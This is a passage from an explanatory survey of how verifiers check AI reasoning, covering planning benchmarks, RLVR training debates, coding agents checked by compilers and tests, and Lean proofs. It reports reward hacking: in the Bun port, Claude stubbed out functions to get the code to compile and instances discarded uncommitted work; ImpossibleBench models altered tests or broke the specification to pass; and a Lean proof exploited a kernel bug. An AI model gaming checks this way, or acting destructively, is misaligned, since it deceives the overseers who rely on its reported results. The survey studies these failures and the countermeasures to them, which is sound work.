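The reward also depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. Kambhampati's group tested the consequences on small transformers trained to solve mazes. The training data included records of A*, a standard path-finding method, so that a program could check the models' intermediate text as well as their paths. Some models were trained on records that belonged to other mazes, and they still found correct paths about as often as models trained on the matching records. Further reinforcement learning raised their accuracy, but their intermediate text remained mostly invalid. Small maze-solvers may be a poor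 guide to large commercial models, but the experiment shows that rewarding right answers can leave the reasoning wrong. A user who needs to trust an answer should therefore check the answer itself.

### Planning without tools

The 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested how well such models plan on their own. It used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from a planning competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the early PlanBench tests. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans afterwards. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task.

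The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the tasks again. Disguised names make no difference to a conventional planner.

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
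| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

With one attempt per task, Gemini's lead of 11 over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is too small to show that Gemini is better. Gemini won clearly at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 to 23) and collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 to 30), which both involve repetitive sequences of actions. Scorpion Maidu won at coordinating planetary rovers (31 to 16) and running a lift (45 to 36).

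The disguised tasks matter more for the sceptical argument, which had relied on the collapse of GPT-4's scores under new names. GPT-5 still solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names changed, so the original names clearly helped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. In its intermediate text, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so memories of similar puzzles may have helped it there. It never identified the other four. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its high score, the score should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise.

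Several of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, so the claim that language models cannot plan is false for the best of these models. A narrower claim about how they plan could still be true, since in Blocksworld Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, a well-known method that needs little search. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its improvement over GPT-4.1, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of that training.

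The models also use far more memory than conventional planners and orders of magnitude more energy. A conventional planner typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on graphics processors. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

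Gemini solved 245 of the tasks, or 68%. When a conventional planner fails, it normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan that looks like a correct one. Without VAL, a user could receive up to 115 bad plans mixed in with the 245 good ones. VAL separates them with very little computation.

### Reachability

Writing a plan requires finding only one route to the goal, but some planning questions require knowledge of every route, such as whether a fact can ever become true or whether every successful plan must pass through a certain condition. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities with ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions in eight categories. They used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right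 and wrong answers.

Two abilities explained the results much better than one. Huang and colleagues call them operational reasoning (working out whether an action is possible now and what it changes) and structural enumeration (working out what can be reached at all). Operational reasoning improved greatly with model size and with longer intermediate text, but structural enumeration barely improved with either. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the main comparison of sizes, scored 93% on checking plans but 7% on questions about which actions can ever become possible.

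The study covered models with up to 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, so the weakness may not extend to the strongest models. It also doesn't contradict Gemini's planning scores, because every task Corrêa and colleagues set asked for a plan, and a model may be good at finding a plan but poor at ruling out all possible plans. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar problem in the Blocksworld simulator, where it declared solvable puzzles unsolvable.

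A tool can enumerate states for a model, but only if the model describes the problem correctly. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to write programs that listed every reachable state. On questions about reachable facts, its accuracy fell from 57% to 35%, mostly because the programs encoded the wrong problem or listed its states incorrectly. When the researchers supplied a complete and correct list instead, accuracy rose to 70%. Across all eight categories, the model's own programs produced correct lists for 325 questions, and the model answered all of them correctly.

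### Adding formal tools

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, used this division of labour with stronger models. In their system, a language model translates a request into PDDL, the formal planning language that VAL reads. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and the language model can revise its translation up to four times in response to error messages. The table gives the success rates of GPT-5.4 alone and inside the system, averaged over three runs of 50 problems:

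| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with formal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and stacking crates (Depots) | 21% | 90% |
| Delivering packages (Logistics) | 49% | 100% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33% | 100% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7% | 100% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 83% | 85% |
| Meetings across a city | 85% | 81% |
| Trips through several cities | 5% | 3% |

The gains on the first four tasks are large, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the same kinds of puzzle with or without the tools. On very long Sokoban puzzles, the tools lowered its score from 76% to 68%. Tools therefore help when the model is weak at the search but can write the formal description, and they can lower performance elsewhere.

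The marking method makes these figures less reliable. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and when it marked the same results three times, GPT-5.4's score on a task varied by up to 12 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the largest gains. A more serious risk is that GPT-5-mini, like the original scoring program for the calendar task, could reject valid plans that differ from the reference. In the trip task, the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 models counted it only for the city of departure. A planner cannot correct this kind of misunderstanding because it solves the problem as the model wrote it.

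### Whether training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. They often measure this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Even when correct answers are rare, 256 attempts usually include one, so training that only made them more frequent would raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same.

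Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The paper reported, roughly, that trained models did better on a first attempt, but that the base models often matched or overtook them when given many attempts. Training had apparently made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, at the expense of rarer ones.

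One possible reason is that a problem gives no training signal when every sampled attempt fails, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. In their tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of half a percentage point. Adding a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the edge of each model's ability, before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Training can therefore take a model past its old limit, but part of the new ability here came from the teacher, since a checker can only accept or reject what the model writes.

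Totals can also hide real learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solved as training went on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise reports that rarely solved problems are most at risk, and recommends protecting the base model's behaviour on them. The training history may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved.

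Other evidence suggests that models learn to combine skills they already have. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model solved 78% of three-part problems after training on problems made by joining two questions, compared with 58% after training on the original questions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger versions and use forms of expression absent from their training, though some forms remained difficult. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produces new combinations only if the model has already mastered the component skills.

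By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. But that representation is only one kind of internal signal, and a model could learn to combine skills without changing it.

Pass@256 is an imperfect measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may therefore be luck. Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that under suitable conditions it also produces new combinations of known skills.

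Training that removes rare right answers may do harm if the model will be used with a sound checker and can make hundreds of attempts, because such a system could have found those answers. A model used without a checker usually gets one attempt, so raising its chance of success from 5% to 80% is a large practical gain, even if the base model could have found the answer with enough attempts.

### New tasks without the checker

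A small experiment suggests that gains from training on checked answers can last without the checker, at least within one kind of task. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had Qwen3-14B solve Blocksworld problems with long intermediate text and kept 24 plans that the verifier VAL accepted. He then trained the same model on those plans to answer directly. The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it used the verifier in the same way. On 80 new problems, with one attempt each and no checker, the number of valid plans rose from 1 to 57. The original model produced 30 when it wrote intermediate text first. Eight repetitions of the training gave between 45 and 70 valid plans.

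All these problems had five or six blocks, so the result shows learning only within a narrow range. Salas also did not find that choosing training plans with VAL was reliably better than letting the model choose them. That comparison was weak because 13 of the 24 problems had only one candidate plan, which every selection method had to use.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. The model then wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none in two domains outside the training set. Reinforcement learning with VAL checking the plans reached its best performance in about half the training time, but the score in the two new domains stayed at zero.

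A result from a model this small is weak evidence about the largest ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 of 180 disguised tasks in domains it did not recognise, which is evidence of much broader ability. But those domains came from a public competition and may have appeared in its training data, so the result does not show how it would perform in a domain it had never seen.

After training, agents can also try to learn by keeping notes on their work. In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, using ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated housework, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. The models' parameters stayed fixed. After a failed task, the agent revised its stored memories, skills or operating instructions without seeing the checker's verdict or the right answer. It could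 then often complete the task it had failed, but its performance on unseen tasks barely improved and sometimes declined. Extending the experiment to 800 tasks did not change this.

Many of the lessons were wrong. An agent might turn "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page. When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, the agents completed more of the tasks they had previously failed. But in four of five set-ups they did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

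Showing the agents the checker's verdicts helped a little. Letting them learn from successful runs helped much more, perhaps because a success gives the agent a whole procedure to copy, while after a failure it has to work out what it should have done. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the successful runs came from tasks the agent could already do reliably and the failures from tasks it had failed three times. The study also does not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the agents' parameters never changed. But many agents in use are in the same position, since they meet unfamiliar tasks with fixed parameters and must interpret their own failures.

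## Software written against compilers and test suites

Programming gives an agent more ready-made checks than most kinds of work. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Most established projects also have a test suite. The results usually arrive within seconds or minutes, and version-control software can restore the old code after a bad edit, so mistakes do little harm until somebody releases the program. However, the checks may not measure what people want.

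### One bug fix, step by step

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. One of its functions looks for a number $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user reported that the function missed a solution when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For instance, 0 is a solution when $n=5$, $p=17$ and $a=17\times17$, because $0^5$ and $a$ are both divisible by 17.

An agent might fix the bug like this:

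1. It finds the function in the project and reads the surrounding code.
2. It writes a small test that expects 0 for these numbers. The test fails, which confirms the bug.
3. It adds a rule that returns 0 whenever $a$ is a multiple of $p$, but leaves out a colon. Python refuses to run the file and points to the faulty line.
4. It adds the colon and runs the whole test suite. The new test passes, but an old one fails, because some users of the function ask for a list of all solutions and the new rule returns a single number.
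5. It reads the error message, returns a list where one is wanted, and runs the tests again. They all pass.

The error in step 3 concerns only the form of the code. Rust's compiler also checks types, so it would have caught the mistake in step 4 before any test ran. But compilers accept a function that returns 1 when it should return 0. A test can catch that mistake, but only for the inputs somebody chose. A machine-checked proof can cover every input. Neither a compiler nor a test can check whether the agent has understood what the user wanted.

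One task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives models a single bug report, about a missing solution, but grades their work with tests for three. The programmers who originally fixed the bug had dealt with two other reports in the same change and written tests for all of them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

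### Many attempts with a hidden test suite

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other set passed both before and after, and is used to check that the model's changes have not broken the rest of the program.

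An early result made combining a weak model with a test suite look very promising. In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

The 56% includes every problem for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. Those tests came from people who had already fixed the bug, and a programmer with a new bug has no such tests for choosing among the attempts. The other 44% stayed unsolved, which fits the earlier evidence that retries help mainly with problems a model sometimes gets right.

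### The port of Bun to Rust

By 2026 developers were using agents on whole programs. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is reporting on his employer's model.

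Before starting the translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide. The work then ran in loops in which one instance of Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once.

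After every file had been translated, none of the program worked. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software grouped by component and divided among the instances. The number of failing test files then fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the whole suite eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Reviewers could also compare each new file with the one it replaced.

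Each check missed things that another caught. When told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stand-ins stopped appearing within hours. The reviewers also found code that had compiled without errors but released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

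The test suite missed at least 19 regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner's team has since fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary update inside a debugging check. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust removes such checks from released programs. This removed the update too, so the feature broke in the released version even though it worked in debugging builds.

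A test can also reject an improvement. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

Some mistakes caused damage before any test could run. About two minutes into the full translation, several instances sharing one copy of the project ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the instances among four copies. Later, the tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times, despite limits on their memory and processor time.

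Bun first released the merged code as a preview, and from 17 June Anthropic used it in Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program, which supports the report that the new version was in wide use. Since the merge, Bun has gone through 11 rounds of automated security review. It has also had continuous fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many generated inputs to find crashes. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

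The rewrite still looks like a success. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. This comparison leaves out the work already put into the old program and its tests, and without them nobody could have known when the agents had finished.

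Other projects have used existing tests in the same way. Scott Chacon had agents rewrite Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, as a Rust library called Grit. Git's developers had already written more than 42,000 tests, and Chacon let the agents keep working toward passing them all.

### GitHub's rebuild of its Copilot agent

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a project of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

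GitHub worked in stages, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once. An interface between the two languages let new Rust components run alongside old TypeScript ones, and GitHub kept releasing the product throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the work, which came in 128 pull requests (proposed changes that others can examine before they enter the main code). Every release put some new code into use, so faults could also appear while most of the old program was still in place.

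This division into stages limits the damage from a fault that the tests miss, but it doesn't make the human review thorough. On average, each pull request accounted for more than 6,000 lines of the finished program, which is a lot to read closely.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) recounts that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of model use. As with Bun, that money paid for a translation. GitHub already had a working product, so thousands of small decisions about what the new one should do had already been made. A team building a new feature has to make those decisions first, and it can't get them from a test suite.

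### Programs that pass and are wrong

Most new code has far weaker tests than Bun's. Stroebl and colleagues measured the consequences using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on the programs that passed and counted those that failed as false positives.

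When the penalty for a bug is larger than the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero. The incorrect programs that passed the original tests also followed the requested naming and commenting rules less closely than the correct programs did. The larger test set exposed the errors, so better tests are a remedy. Much of the problem came from a minority of exercises with poor original tests.

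Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed their tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that a larger share of the wrong programs passed when the model was stronger. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

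Because the same tests can perform so differently, Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the model changes.

### Errors in the benchmark's own tests

Experienced programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench, but many are unreliable for checking other people's solutions because they were written to confirm one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

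In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500. Its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a right solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed.
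- In 18.8%, the tests also checked behaviour that the description did not request, as in the SymPy example.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, that a competent programmer could fail because of the tests or the description. These flaws may help explain why Iyengar's data include 26 problems, out of 500, that none of the 175 submitted agent systems solved. The audit was less suited to finding tests that accept wrong programs, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

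GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible as written. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, but GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its intermediate text which version of the software had introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only another problem's ID, reproduced details of both the description and the human-written fix.

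The model simply retrieved an existing fix, which passed the tests. The retrieval doesn't matter to someone who only wants the bug fixed, but it means the score overstates how well the model will do on a bug that nobody has fixed before.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken.

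The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the higher count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

### What maintainers would accept

Even a sound test leaves out much of what a project requires of a change. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

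Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. After an adjustment for that strictness, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the benchmark than by the maintainers' standard.

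Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the reported problem. Style and conventions matter less for a program that nobody will maintain, but patches with the other two faults are false positives in the ordinary sense.

The result has two important limits. The agents got only one submission, whereas human programmers normally revise their work in response to review comments. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks. A better process might close much of the gap, but the extra information would come from a person.

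The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, for 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. OpenAI measured its much higher rate of faulty tests on problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be more common.

### Passing by breaking the specification

Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. In programming, an agent may alter the tests, or write code that produces the expected results without solving the problem. Ordinary benchmarks count such a program as a success, so the behaviour is hard to measure.

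*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter exercises, and changes the tests to contradict the written description. One version alters a single expected result, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two disagreed. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%, because any program that passes must violate the description.

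GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered result. On those with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 about 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the shorter exercises with one altered result. More capable models generally passed more of the SWE-bench problems, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These figures come from 2025 models given tests designed to be impossible, so they do not measure how often a current agent cheats at everyday work. But such tests are not purely artificial, since OpenAI found tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose descriptions contradicted their tests.

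Allowing several submissions, with reports of failed tests, raised both honest success and cheating. Averaged over the models, honest success on the original SWE-bench problems rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on the conflicting version rose from 33% to 38%. An agent can use a report of a failed test to correct a mistake, but also to learn what it must produce to pass.

Several countermeasures worked, at least for some models. All the rates below are for problems with conflicting tests:

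| Countermeasure | Problems | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of looser ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions instead of looser ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
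| A way to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The last two rows suggest that much of the cheating came from the set-up, which required agents to continue for a fixed number of turns even when the right response was to report the contradiction. Once agents could end the run by asking for help, the two OpenAI models mostly did so, while Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less. This option is probably worth including in such a loop, since it lowered honest performance only slightly.

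Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also removed the feedback that made the loop useful, and performance on the original problems fell. Making the tests read-only kept the feedback and stopped agents from altering them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but it left other ways to cheat. A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others back for a final check, as Stroebl and colleagues did with HumanEval. The agent can use the visible tests to find its mistakes, and a program written only to satisfy them will probably fail the rest.

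Review by a second model helps less on large programs. Language models reviewing the cheating attempts detected 86–89% of them on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

A reviewer can also reject correct work. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had one attempt at each problem, filtering its patches through the judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. The judge became useful when the agent could make several attempts.

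### When the agent writes the tests

The test that the agent wrote in step 2 of the SymPy example is less independent than the project's older tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the test and the code. The agent's rule returns 0 as the only solution whenever $a$ is a multiple of $p$. This is right if $p$ is prime, as 17 is. But if $p=4$, $n=2$ and $a=4$, both 0 and 2 are solutions, because $2^2$ also leaves no remainder when divided by 4. An agent that overlooks this case will leave it out of both the code and the test, so the test will pass.

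SWE-bench selects tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and an agent can apply the same rule to the tests it writes. This excludes tests that would pass whatever the code did. The rule doesn't expose the missing case, since the test with 17 fails before the fix and passes after it. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how their results would change if a language model wrote the tests.

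*ImpossibleBench* contains some indirect evidence about errors in model-written tests, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its altered tests. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the original human fix and the unchanged program, both of which should have failed. They discarded 8.8% of the tests with one altered result and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two programs passed. They caught these errors with a program they already knew to be correct, which an agent writing new software does not have.

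Models may also be worse than people at noticing that a test is too weak. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%. The two groups disagreed about how to classify flaws, so the difference is only suggestive. Having a separate model review code is still better than having no reviewer, and the reviewers in the Bun project found real bugs. But those reviewers were instances of the same model that wrote the code, and Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own.

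Some checks do not require anyone to write down expected answers. If an older program does the same job, software can run both on the same inputs and report every difference, though somebody must then decide which is right. Fuzzing needs no older program because it looks for crashes, which are almost always faults, but it misses wrong results that don't cause a crash. Bun's fuzzing software now sends each fault to Claude, which writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix. People review the result before it enters the program.

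## Mathematics checked by proof software

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those a test suite misses, and programs called proof assistants check proofs step by step. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It comes about as close as any tool an agent can use to being a sound, repeatable verifier that takes few resources to run. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) links Lean's popularity to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

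### A short proof and a failed step

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. *Lean (proof assistant)*, an encyclopedia article, gives this example:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions $p$ and $q$, if "$p$ and $q$" is true, then so is "$q$ and $p$". The other lines are the proof. `intro h` assumes "$p$ and $q$" and calls the assumption `h`. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two smaller ones, first $q$ and then $p$. The second half of the assumption, `h.right`, proves $q$, and `h.left` proves $p$.

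If the fourth line used `h.left` by mistake, Lean would report a type mismatch there, stating that `h.left` has type `p` but is expected to have type `q`. Lean uses this programming term because it treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A model can learn from the message which step is faulty, what that step proves and what it should have proved.

One part of Lean expands commands such as `apply` into a complete proof, and a program called the kernel checks every step of that proof against the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a lucky guess. New proofs can also build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already formalised (written in Lean). Taylor (2026),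 in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as his main reason for using Lean.

Because such a checker lets through almost no false positives, even a model that rarely writes a correct proof can be useful.

### A bug in the kernel

The guarantee depends on the kernel working as designed, and in July 2026 it did not. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

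In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the file exploited a gap in the kernel, which did not check all the contents of one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", from which any statement can be proved. The developers posted a fix an hour after the report.

The file had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in another language. That copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to get past both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A system that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding such bugs.

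*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but not in the compiler that builds it. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so a second check adds almost no time to ordinary work.

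Very large proofs take more computing resources to check. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

### Drafting and repair

A model working with Lean writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and rewrites the parts that failed. It can also divide a hard theorem into smaller ones and write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, under each. Lean then checks whether the smaller theorems would imply the main one, and the model can prove them later. A bad step does no damage because the model can delete it.

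Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this approach famous. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems with proofs written in Lean. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal standard. DeepMind's paper on the system appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

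AlphaProof trained by reinforcement learning on millions of problems, with Lean checking its proofs. A language model had translated these problems into Lean from ordinary mathematical prose. A mistranslated problem could still be useful for training, because Lean would correctly check a proof of the mistranslated version. For the contest, people translated the questions by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem.

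By 2026, general-purpose models could do this on a far larger scale. The 13 million lines that Buzzard examined were a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

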